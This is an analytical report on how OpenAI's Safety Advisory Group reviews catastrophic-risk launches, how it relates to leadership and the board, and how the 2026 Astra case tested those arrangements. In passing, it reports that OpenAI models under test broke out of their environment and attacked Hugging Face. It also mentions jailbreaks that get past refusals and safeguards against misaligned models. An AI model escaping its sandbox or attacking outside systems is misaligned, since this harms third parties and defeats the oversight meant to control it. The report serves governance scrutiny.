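# OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group: how it works, who runs it and how independent it is

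## What the Safety Advisory Group is and who has led it

The Safety Advisory Group is a committee of senior staff at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It reviews the evidence on whether a new AI model could help cause harm on the scale of a disaster, judges whether the planned protections are good enough, and recommends what the company should do. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy on the most severe risks of its models, the decision is made by "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates. Leadership can accept the group's advice, reject it, or act without waiting for it, so the group cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster".

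The group does decide a few narrower matters itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a given capability could lead to severe harm and set the danger levels that OpenAI tests for. It also makes the final call when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This second power is important because a model outside the framework never comes up for review. However, the clause that lets Leadership decide without the group has no exceptions, so it presumably applies to these matters too.

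The group dates from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023. A month earlier, OpenAI's board had dismissed the CEO, Sam Altman, who returned within a week while most of the directors gave up their seats. The 2023 version doesn't link the two events, but OpenAI wrote the group's rules at a time when who could overrule whom was in question at the company. Under those rules, the group advises, the CEO decides, and the board can reverse the CEO's decisions.

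### The risks it reviews

The threshold for the group's attention is high. In the 2025 version, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 version had the same dollar figure but referred to severe harm to "many individuals", and it expressly included existential risk. A chatbot that worsens one user's mental illness falls far below either threshold. Political persuasion, which OpenAI tracked under the 2023 version, has also fallen below the threshold since 2025, and OpenAI has moved it to other policies.

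OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, also gives the group some work below that threshold. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. When OpenAI accepts such a risk, it writes a justification, with the group's recommendations as one input. OpenAI did not intend the new document to replace the older Preparedness Framework, which it described at the release as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

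To tell when a model is getting dangerous, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches High when its abilities significantly increase an existing route to severe harm. It reaches Critical when they pose a meaningful risk of a new kind of route, one with no ready precedent. The 2023 version also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI dropped on the ground that they played no part in how it ran the process. The thresholds apply in three areas, the Tracked Categories:

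| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what 2021 tools offered, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat with no human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a high-level goal alone |
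| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, shown for instance by a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

A model at High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it and suitable security while OpenAI develops it. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In all three categories, OpenAI also said it would halt further development until it had specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

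That provision was hypothetical in April 2025, when OpenAI had no model at Critical and wrote that it expected to update the framework before it had one. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. It said OpenAI would "evolve" the framework but gave no new text. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation, the first of its kind, and linked to the April 2025 policy as the one the company was applying. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and said the company was still working on a framework to codify them.

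OpenAI does not appear to have revised the Preparedness Framework since the 2025 version, so that version is the best guide to the group's powers, although OpenAI now wants something broader. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, writes that most of the framework dates to December 2023. This is only half right for the capability thresholds, which OpenAI reworked in 2025. It is much more accurate for the rules on the group itself, because the 2025 version kept whole sentences of them from the earlier one.

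### Who does what

The 2023 version describes four parties. A Preparedness team tests models for dangerous capabilities and writes reports. The Safety Advisory Group weighs those reports and makes a recommendation. OpenAI Leadership makes the decision, and the board of directors oversees Leadership and can overrule it.

Since May 2024 the board has had a Safety and Security Committee for this oversight, which is easily confused with the Safety Advisory Group because of its name. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel with authority to halt a release. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board includes the committee, has since announced that Paul Christiano will join the committee. The Safety Advisory Group consists of employees and has no authority to halt a release.

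The 2025 version never names the Preparedness team, though it still describes the other three parties: the group, Leadership and the board's committee. The sentence that allowed "the Preparedness team" to ask the group for an urgent review of a fast-developing risk now uses "we" instead. The 2025 version also drops the monthly report that the team owed the group, Leadership and the board, and it doesn't specify who compiles the documents that the group reads before a launch. In place of the team, it refers to "the safety organization leader", who is to oversee the framework as a whole with the group.

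### How members and the chair get their seats

OpenAI Leadership appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year, and Leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI says this is meant to keep some continuity of knowledge while bringing in fresh perspectives. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI expects the role to rotate. OpenAI set no limit on how many terms a member or chair may serve.

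OpenAI does not require the group to vote or meet a quorum, and it does not require the chair to pass minority views on to Leadership. If members disagree about a model, the chair can decide, so the group's recommendation to the CEO may be the judgment of one person whom the CEO chose. OpenAI does promise to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so they might learn of a disagreement.

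The framework doesn't specify how many members the group has or what qualifications they need, and it doesn't protect them from removal. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, describes the group only as "a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders". The group can ask outside experts for an opinion, but the framework doesn't give them seats.

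In the 2023 version, OpenAI wrote that Leadership would appoint the members and chair "in consultation with" the board, and added that this was common for important roles in general. The 2025 version omits that sentence. OpenAI did not list the omission among the twelve items in that version's change log, one of which covers governance.

It is hard to say how much influence the board lost. The 2023 rule gave directors a chance to object before a chair took office, and the current text does not guarantee them one. But the board could not have blocked an appointment under the old rule, and leadership may still consult it in practice. Outside critics of the group have also focused on the CEO's control over appointments.

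### The one chair known by name

Sandhini Agarwal appears to be the only person publicly known to have led the group. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that Agarwal, who had then been at the company for five years, was the chair. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, Agarwal had led the group for two months, which puts the start at around February 2025. OpenAI does not seem to have said who chaired the group in the fourteen months before that.

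The fullest public account of the group's place in the company comes from the same conversation. The spokesperson said OpenAI had recently restructured its safety organisation and consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". Agarwal was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which protections a model needed. On paper the group makes recommendations, but by this account its chair also ran the process that produced them, which is a larger role than the word "advisory" suggests. Obsolete mistakenly wrote that the 2025 version introduced the group, which was by then sixteen months old.

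Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's departure as head of preparedness prompted the article. He had given up the post some weeks earlier and announced on LinkedIn a new job as an "intern" on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. He had held the post only since July 2024, when OpenAI moved the first head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to other research. OpenAI did not publicly announce either change at the time. The spokesperson also said that several teams now shared the preparedness work, with separate groups for matters such as capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations.

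It is not publicly known whether Agarwal still chairs the group. A one-year term that began in February 2025 would have ended in February 2026, and Leadership could have renewed it or appointed someone else. OpenAI does not appear to have ever published a list of the group's members.

Job titles don't reliably show who sits on the Safety Advisory Group. The Frontier Governance Framework lists the group, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness and the Chief Information Security Officer separately among those who may propose changes to the document. The holders of those three posts may be members of the group, or they may only supply it with evidence.

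### The staff around the group in 2026

More is public about the people whose work feeds the group, and turnover among them was quick in 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that in late December 2025 the company was advertising for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution. By early February it had hired Dylan Scandinaro from a safety role at its main rival, Anthropic, according to Noqta's *OpenAI Hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness* (2026). Johannes Heidecke, another senior figure in OpenAI's safety work, reportedly left in July.

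In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. This was weeks after OpenAI models under test had broken out of their environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Engadget repeated the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026). The Next Web also repeated it in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), which says the company described the change as streamlining before a stock-market listing. Both articles retell the Financial Times report, so they add little evidence for it.

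OpenAI denied it the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin added the denial at the top of the article, conceded that The Next Web should have asked for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

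Both accounts describe senior staff in charge of separate subjects, and OpenAI's list of subjects matches the three Tracked Categories exactly. They disagree about whether those people still form a team. The disagreement may be partly about the word "team", particularly as OpenAI had told Obsolete sixteen months earlier that several teams shared the work. It would be more substantial if the company had ended a unit that it rebuilt under Scandinaro in February, but the denial does not make clear whether that happened. The denial says that the research leaders report to Jain, and the part quoted by The Next Web does not mention a head of preparedness, so it is unclear whether Scandinaro still holds that post.

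The reorganisation broke no written rule about the Safety Advisory Group, because the 2025 version gives the Preparedness team no duties by name. The group must still receive a report on each covered model's capabilities before launch. But Constantin writes that no single team now has a complete view, and if that is right, it is up to Jain and the group to combine the evidence on the three categories. OpenAI has not named the group's current members.

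## How a launch decision passes through the group

The Safety Advisory Group's work on a launch begins before the model exists. OpenAI writes a threat model for each Tracked Category, and the group approves it. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, and there must be a plausible way for it to cause harm. That harm must be severe, must not have been possible with the tools of about 2021, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

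The review procedure covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, as well as AI agents that only its staff will use, if they are a substantial advance. An old model can be reviewed again if OpenAI wants to publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or let customers fine-tune it. When it is unclear whether a deployment needs a review, the group decides.

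### From test scores to a finding

OpenAI runs every covered model through automated tests called scalable evaluations. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical capability. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to release, including practical matters such as troubleshooting laboratory work. To find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

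The results go to the group in a Capabilities Report. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it recommends safeguards, unless OpenAI has already built and assessed them. If it finds that the model hasn't crossed one, it can recommend taking no further action. If it can't tell, it can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve laboratory studies, outside evaluators, or experts trying to get dangerous help from the model.

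The scores are only part of the determination, which OpenAI describes as a "holistic judgment" that also considers, for instance, how sound the tests were. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI wrote that it had sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model was. The group could also discount a high score if it distrusted the test. The 2025 version lets the group clear a model whose scores stay below the indicative thresholds, but has no specific rule for a model whose scores exceed them without convincing the group. Presumably the group would then ask for a deep dive.

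### From safeguards to a recommendation

For a model over a threshold, OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm and matches each to specific protections. It also includes evidence of how well those protections work, an estimate of the remaining risk, and any limits of the information. OpenAI expects most releases to reuse protections from earlier ones, so the group may often judge whether an old argument still holds for a new model.

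At High, all three categories require tighter security. Biology and cybersecurity also require protections against misuse before an outside release, and cybersecurity requires protections against a misaligned model (one that pursues harmful goals on its own) before large-scale use inside OpenAI. AI self-improvement lists only the security requirement, but when discussing models that can act alone for long periods, OpenAI named a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" for any model at High.

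At the Critical level, the group has much less guidance, because the 2025 version of the framework sets no standard for adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said OpenAI "hasn't yet figured out" how to respond to Critical capabilities.

In judging whether the safeguards are enough, the group must weigh four kinds of evidence:

- the model's level of capability, from the Capabilities Report
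- the harms that the threat model associates with that level, with expert advice where needed
- the safeguards and how well they work, from the Safeguards Report
- the baseline risk that already exists because other companies have released comparable models

The group can then recommend deployment if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can also ask for more evidence that they work, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger safeguards or different release conditions that would be enough.

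These options don't include recommending against release outright, although the group could come close by recommending safeguards that nobody has built yet. The group must also "strive" to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk. In the 2023 version, OpenAI followed nearly the same sentence with an acknowledgement that a pause in deployment or development might be necessary as a last resort. It left that acknowledgement out in 2025. The recommendation then goes to OpenAI Leadership.

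### When a rival releases an unprotected model

OpenAI also allows itself to relax the safeguards it requires in a category if it has rigorously confirmed that another company released a model at High or Critical in that category without comparable safeguards. Such a release makes the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, and OpenAI's own safeguards then prevent less harm than before. To relax them, OpenAI must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other company, sharing information to back this up.

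OpenAI could easily be more protective than a company with no safeguards, so in the worst cases the real constraint would be its own estimate of the overall risk. OpenAI may pass that test more easily the more reckless the rival has been, because a release adds less to a danger that is already large. Outsiders could check the public acknowledgement more easily than the other conditions.

OpenAI did not specify what part the group plays in this decision. But the group already considers other companies' models as part of the baseline risk in every review, and OpenAI does not have to announce this. A rival's release could therefore make the group more willing to recommend a launch even if OpenAI has not formally relaxed its requirements.

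### Emergencies and drills

The 2025 version keeps a fast track for rare cases when a risk of severe harm develops quickly. OpenAI can ask the group to process a report urgently, and the chair should coordinate with Leadership on any immediate response. In a hypothetical example OpenAI gave in 2023, the Preparedness team discovers a much better way of prompting a model and now forecasts that a model still in training will reach "critical" risk in cybersecurity within six months. The group and the CEO agree, and development stops until OpenAI has mitigations to keep the risk at "high" or below.

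The fast track has no deadline, unlike the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026. When that system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI did not mention the Safety Advisory Group in its account of the system.

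In 2023 the group also had to call for safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year. OpenAI wanted the drills to build "muscle memory" for emergencies and to test how its response would hold up under the pressures of its business and culture. In 2025 it "deprioritized" them, saying it was moving to continuous red-teaming (deliberate attacks on its own safeguards), which it considered more durable. This seems at best a partial replacement, because red-teaming can reveal a failing filter but can't test whether executives would halt a profitable launch at short notice.

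### How the 2023 procedure differed

The group's general task changed little between the versions, but the rules for reaching a recommendation changed much more. Two months before the rewrite, in an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the group as evaluating "risk levels, thresholds, and mitigation strategies". That description would still be fair.

| | 2023 version | 2025 version |
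|---|---|---|
| Regular evidence | A monthly report from the Preparedness team | A Capabilities Report before each covered launch |
| When OpenAI tests | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before deployment, and at a chosen point in development if OpenAI foresees a severe risk |
| Scale | Low, medium, high and critical, with one score before mitigation and another after it | High and Critical, with a separate assessment of the safeguards |
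| Condition for release | A score of medium or below after mitigation | At High or above, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Condition for further development | A score of high or below after mitigation | At Critical, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the scores, at intervals the group sets | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a launch warrants it and testers are available |

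The 2023 ceiling depended on running the same tests twice, once without mitigations and once with them. In the 2025 change log, OpenAI called this a "flawed approach" and said it would assess each safeguard individually instead. It added that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability.

OpenAI did not spell out the flaw. A model trained to refuse may score low on a test even though a user with a good jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusals) can recover the full capability. Conversely, protections outside the model, such as monitoring users or checking their identity, could make a release much safer without changing the model's score. The 2023 version suggested limiting a release to trusted parties as a mitigation, but running the tests again could not have measured the benefit.

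OpenAI also had a practical reason for the change. It wrote in April 2025 that its models' limitations had so far made them safe to deploy in the tracked areas, even without safeguards, but that it was "on the cusp" of models for which this would no longer be true. It seems to have replaced the ceiling before any model reached it.

Better measurement is a fairly strong reason for the change, but OpenAI could have improved its measurements and still published a limit on the risk it would accept. The framework doesn't define "sufficiently minimize" numerically. OpenAI is supposed to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the framework gives only examples of what it might measure, not the results it requires. Two groups could therefore read the same Safeguards Report, reach opposite conclusions, and both comply with the policy.

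The group had to exercise judgement under the old ceiling too, because someone had to decide whether a model was at "medium" or "high". OpenAI called its own definitions of the levels "speculative", and the sample scorecard had placeholders such as "X%" where the test results would go. But if OpenAI had rated a model "high" after mitigation and released it anyway, outsiders could have seen that it had broken its rule.

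*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on LessWrong, grants that the old "low" and "medium" levels could be seen as non-functional, since OpenAI was willing to release medium-risk models and any decent model would reach that level. But it defends them as part of a scale that helped people think about how dangerous different models were. Readers of the old scorecard could see a model move from low to medium, while a finding of "not High" covers both levels.

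The wording on outside checks also became looser. In 2023 OpenAI said that qualified, independent third parties "will" audit the scores and the mitigations, although its worked examples made this conditional on finding such auditors. The 2025 version has no equivalent audit. OpenAI will work with outside testers if it thinks a launch warrants it, and the group "may opt" to get independent expert opinions on its evidence. The group thus lost its power to set an audit schedule, and the change log does not list this among the key changes.

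### A model with High biological capability

Suppose tests show a new model can guide someone with introductory biology training through making a known pathogen. That model would rate High under both versions.

Under the 2023 version, the Preparedness team enters "high" as the score before mitigation in its monthly report. Once the chair accepts the evidence, OpenAI must tighten security to prevent theft of the model, and it can't release the model until the score after mitigation falls to "medium". The team consults its colleagues and proposes mitigations. After the group agrees to them, the chair sends the plan to Leadership for a decision and copies of the documents to the board. The team then repeats the tests on the protected model. In this category, "medium" means that the model gives meaningful help to people who are already experts. If the protected model can still coach a beginner,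 OpenAI can't release it but can continue developing it.

Under the 2025 version, the group reads the Capabilities Report, perhaps asks for a laboratory study, and finds that the model is at High. Safeguards don't change that rating. The Safeguards Report might describe training the model to refuse, automatic monitors that block dangerous exchanges, and identity checks on users. The evidence might include how much effort expert attackers needed to get past the refusals and how quickly OpenAI fixes a jailbreak after learning of it. The group weighs all this and whether rival models already offer the same help, then makes its recommendation.

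The two procedures could lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose skilled attackers sometimes get past a model's refusals, but monitors catch nearly all of them before they learn anything useful. In 2023 OpenAI said it would run the second round of tests on the worst case it knew of, so this model might have stayed at "high" and not been released. Today the group could recommend releasing it. A model that refuses every test question but gives way to a common jailbreak the testers missed might have passed in 2023, whereas a good Safeguards Report should expose the weakness. The 2025 procedure is better suited to finding weak safeguards, but it also leaves more room to release a model with a dangerous capability if its safeguards are strong.

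OpenAI has also narrowed its definition of High in biology. The 2023 definition included helping an expert develop any novel threat, even a weak one, which OpenAI regarded as an early sign of catastrophic ones. The 2025 definition keeps only help to novices, and a novel threat now counts under Critical if it is highly dangerous. A model that helped experts make weak new agents but was no use to novices would have been High under the old definition and might be below High under the current one.

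According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's models were approaching the High threshold in biology in June 2025. OpenAI responded by strengthening safeguards, expanding testing, working with outside experts and adding security controls.

### A model that is High on persuasion

OpenAI's first worked example, from 2023, is about persuasion. In it, a newly trained model scores "high", which at the time meant that its content was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", someone who could dramatically affect an election. The group's chair accepts the evidence. OpenAI holds back the release and protects the model against theft, in this case probably by foreign disinformation groups. Leadership agrees with the group's plan, and the board doesn't overrule the decision. OpenAI releases the model after later tests put the risk at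 "medium" with mitigations in place and an outside audit confirms this.

Under the 2025 version, the group would still review the same model if it were a frontier model, but persuasion would not be one of the tracked risks. The model's Capabilities Report would not need a persuasion score, and no rule would hold back its release for being too persuasive. The 2025 version also has no rule for the old "critical" level of persuasion, at which a model could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. The 2023 version would have stopped further development of such a model until OpenAI had reduced the risk.

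Besides citing the threshold for severe harm, OpenAI said it removed persuasion because many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It now addresses persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, its restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also left persuasion out of its Research Categories, which are areas it studies without formally tracking, such as nuclear risks and models that copy themselves. The group receives the results of OpenAI's periodic reviews of these areas.

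Part of the subject has since returned as "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference and is among the risks the Frontier Governance Framework covers. But OpenAI called its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and set no graded levels for it, though it did for cyberattacks and weapons. It also thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The group may therefore have a say on manipulation, but it has no threshold to apply.

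### What the public sees of a review

OpenAI publishes the results of its reviews mainly in system cards. For major deployments, it promises to disclose the scope of its testing, the results in each Tracked Category and its reasons for deploying the model. If the model is beyond the High threshold, it also promises to disclose the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation or say whether Leadership followed it.

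OpenAI does not always make the group's role clear when it announces a finding. When it said in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it cited internal evaluations and expert assessments but did not mention the group. OpenAI also did not say whether it had used the fast track, which would have been an obvious choice because the company had reached its conclusion only the night before.

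### The unfinished rewrite and the new stage reviews

The promised rewrite of the framework appears not to have been published by early December 2026, so the group's duties are still those of April 2025. OpenAI's statements suggest that the new rules will apply earlier in a model's life. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier in development. In September, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) run continues. The group's present procedure mostly covers launches. If the group also had to review the documents for training runs, it would have to make judgements much earlier, with less evidence about the finished model.

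OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. It is unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group carries out these reviews. The 2025 version already requires the group to assess a frontier model before external deployment, so the second review at least overlaps with its existing job. The first overlaps less, because the 2025 version covers internal agents that substantially advance the frontier and models that may pose a severe risk during development, but doesn't require the group to review every model that staff begin to use.

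## What leadership and the board can do with the group's advice

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI Leadership (the CEO or the CEO's designate) makes "all final decisions" after the Safety Advisory Group gives its recommendation. These include whether to deploy a model and whether to accept its residual risk, the risk of severe harm that remains once safeguards are in place.

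In principle, the "sufficiently minimize" standard limits what Leadership can accept, but Leadership also makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. If the group found the safeguards too weak and the CEO disagreed, OpenAI could release the model and maintain that it had followed the framework. The group has to give reasons for its recommendation, but Leadership doesn't have to answer them. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasons for deploying a major model.

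Both versions of the framework also allow Leadership to decide without the group's participation, so that the group can't "filibuster", or block a decision by drawing out its review. There is a reasonable case for such a rule, because the group has no deadline and could otherwise hold up a release indefinitely by asking for more tests. In an emergency, the CEO may also need to shut a system down before the group can meet. A deadline and an exception for emergencies would have solved both problems, but OpenAI put no such limits on the rule. Leadership doesn't have to record why it acted alone or notify the board.

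Taken literally, the rule would even allow the CEO to release a model that the group had never seen. This seems to conflict with the group's duty to review every deployment the framework covers. The filibuster clause begins with "for the avoidance of doubt", which suggests that Leadership's power would take precedence.

The group can also recommend longer-term investments in safety that it expects future models to need, but Leadership decides whether to fund them. Similarly, the group reviews each proposed change to the framework and makes a recommendation, and Leadership decides whether to adopt the change. The group should therefore have a say in the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026, including any change to the group's own powers, but it can't veto the changes.

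### What reaches the board

The board can overrule Leadership, but only if it knows about decisions it might want to reverse. Under the 2023 version, the group's chair shared the case for a decision with both Leadership and the board, and the board received the relevant documents without having to ask.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that the board's Safety and Security Committee "will be given visibility into processes". The committee can review decisions and require reports and information from Leadership. The board can still reverse a decision or order a different course of action.

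Suppose the group finds a model's safeguards inadequate and the CEO approves the release anyway. Under the 2023 version of the framework, the board would have received the chair's case. Under the 2025 version, the committee could demand it, but it would first have to know about the disagreement, and it would have to ask the CEO, whose decision was in question. The framework doesn't give the chair a direct route to the committee. Employees who learned of the disagreement could report suspected violations through OpenAI's policy for raising concerns, but overruling the group isn't a violation.

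In practice, "visibility" could mean much more than this. In February 2025, OpenAI said the committee oversees major model releases, which would be difficult if it learned of them only afterwards. But what the directors see depends on how OpenAI chooses to brief them, whereas the 2023 rule guaranteed them the documents.

Timing matters because the board can't reverse every decision. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

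### The committee that can stop a launch

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, five months after the company published the first rules for the Safety Advisory Group. Like the group, the committee was advisory at first. Carrier Management (2024) reported that it would make recommendations to the board on safety and security, and that the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman would help lead it. CEO Sam Altman was also a member, so he helped oversee his own decisions. OpenAI attached several safety executives to the committee.

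That changed in September 2024, when Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter became its chair. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that OpenAI was making it an independent "Board oversight committee" with authority to delay launches over safety concerns. The committee was independent of management, though its members were still OpenAI directors.

The next change came when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and the committee is part of the Foundation's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent a year reviewing OpenAI's plans, and the company made commitments to both. The Foundation says the committee's authority over safety and security covers all of OpenAI, including the business.

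Fortune's 2025 article described Kolter's oversight as a key part of these agreements, along with a promise to put safety and security ahead of financial considerations. Kolter would not be a director of the business but could attend its board meetings as an observer. He said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, such as requesting a delay until OpenAI had put certain protections in place. He would not say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release.

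The agreements gave two state governments a stake in the committee's authority. The Safety Advisory Group appears to have had no comparable backing, because its powers came from a company policy that Leadership could change.

The restructuring also left the framework out of date on one point. In April 2025 OpenAI gave the power to reverse decisions to "the Board", but it now has two boards, and Taylor chairs both. The power presumably belongs to the Foundation's board, since the Foundation controls the business.

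| Body | Who sits on it | Power over a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Employees whom Leadership appoints | Recommends what to do, but can't stop a launch |
| OpenAI Leadership | The CEO or the CEO's designate | Approves or refuses the launch and accepts any residual risk |
| Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation | Reviews decisions, requires information from Leadership, and can delay or halt a launch |
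| Board of directors | Presumably the full Foundation board | Can reverse Leadership's decision or order a different course |

People have confused the advisory group with the board since the beginning. Sumability's headline, *OpenAI Forms Safety Board to Assess AI Risks, Can Veto Risky Systems*, combined the advisory group and the board's veto, though the summary below it distinguished the two.

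In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of the business. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He can therefore question the technical evidence behind the group's recommendations.

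In a footnote to the announcement, the OpenAI Foundation wrote that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" Christiano would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Senior Technical Advisor is his title at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests models, so the footnote probably means that he will stay out of those matters in his government job but take full part in the committee's work.

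### The group's place in the Frontier Governance Framework

The group also has a role in the Frontier Governance Framework, the legal compliance document that OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May 2026. Under it, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk enough. The company's written justification for accepting a risk must include the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts inform the justification "as available and appropriate". It isn't clear whether this phrase covers the group or only the experts. If it covers the group, OpenAI could write the justification without the group's advice, just as Leadership can make a decision without it.

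The document doesn't create a new decision-maker above the group. For details of how OpenAI governs deployments, it refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that contains the filibuster clause. It does give another board a role in the EU, where OpenAI Ireland Limited is legally the provider of the company's most capable models and its directors oversee the risks.

The group is also one of seven parties that can propose amendments, including the General Counsel, the Chief Compliance Officer and executive leadership. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and decides which updates the document needs. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board for oversight, and OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

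The group has a stronger position when OpenAI amends the Preparedness Framework, because it reviews every proposed change. But OpenAI hasn't promised to present those changes to the committee, so the company can amend the document that determines the group's powers with less involvement from the board.

### Astra and the duty to halt development

Astra was the first test of these arrangements at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, which was still in development. It introduced stricter security, monitored every use of the model as an agent, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

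The 2025 version required OpenAI to "halt further development" at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not halt all development. When it announced the rewritten framework on 18 August, it said that some Astra training and testing met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. It had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI later said that the two-week pause was a response to its models breaking into Hugging Face, and that Astra was not involved.

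On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at Critical and announced that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The company did not mention the duty to halt in any of these three announcements.

OpenAI can defend this in two ways. The rule applies to models that have reached Critical, and until 1 September OpenAI only suspected that Astra had. The rule also requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had new safety and security requirements in place by the time it restarted the large run. On 1 September it said publicly that safeguards for a model at Critical must "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model against well-defended critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own.

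OpenAI's past practice weakens the first defence. The company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that it was, and by that practice Astra would have counted as Critical from 7 August. OpenAI was still working out its stricter controls then, and on 18 August it wrote that it had only "started implementing" some of them.

The second defence is better, but outsiders can't check it. The description from 1 September sets goals but no measurable level of protection. OpenAI also did not say who decided that its requirements amounted to a Critical standard, or whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed them. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model. If it had done so, outsiders could have compared what it did in August with a published standard.

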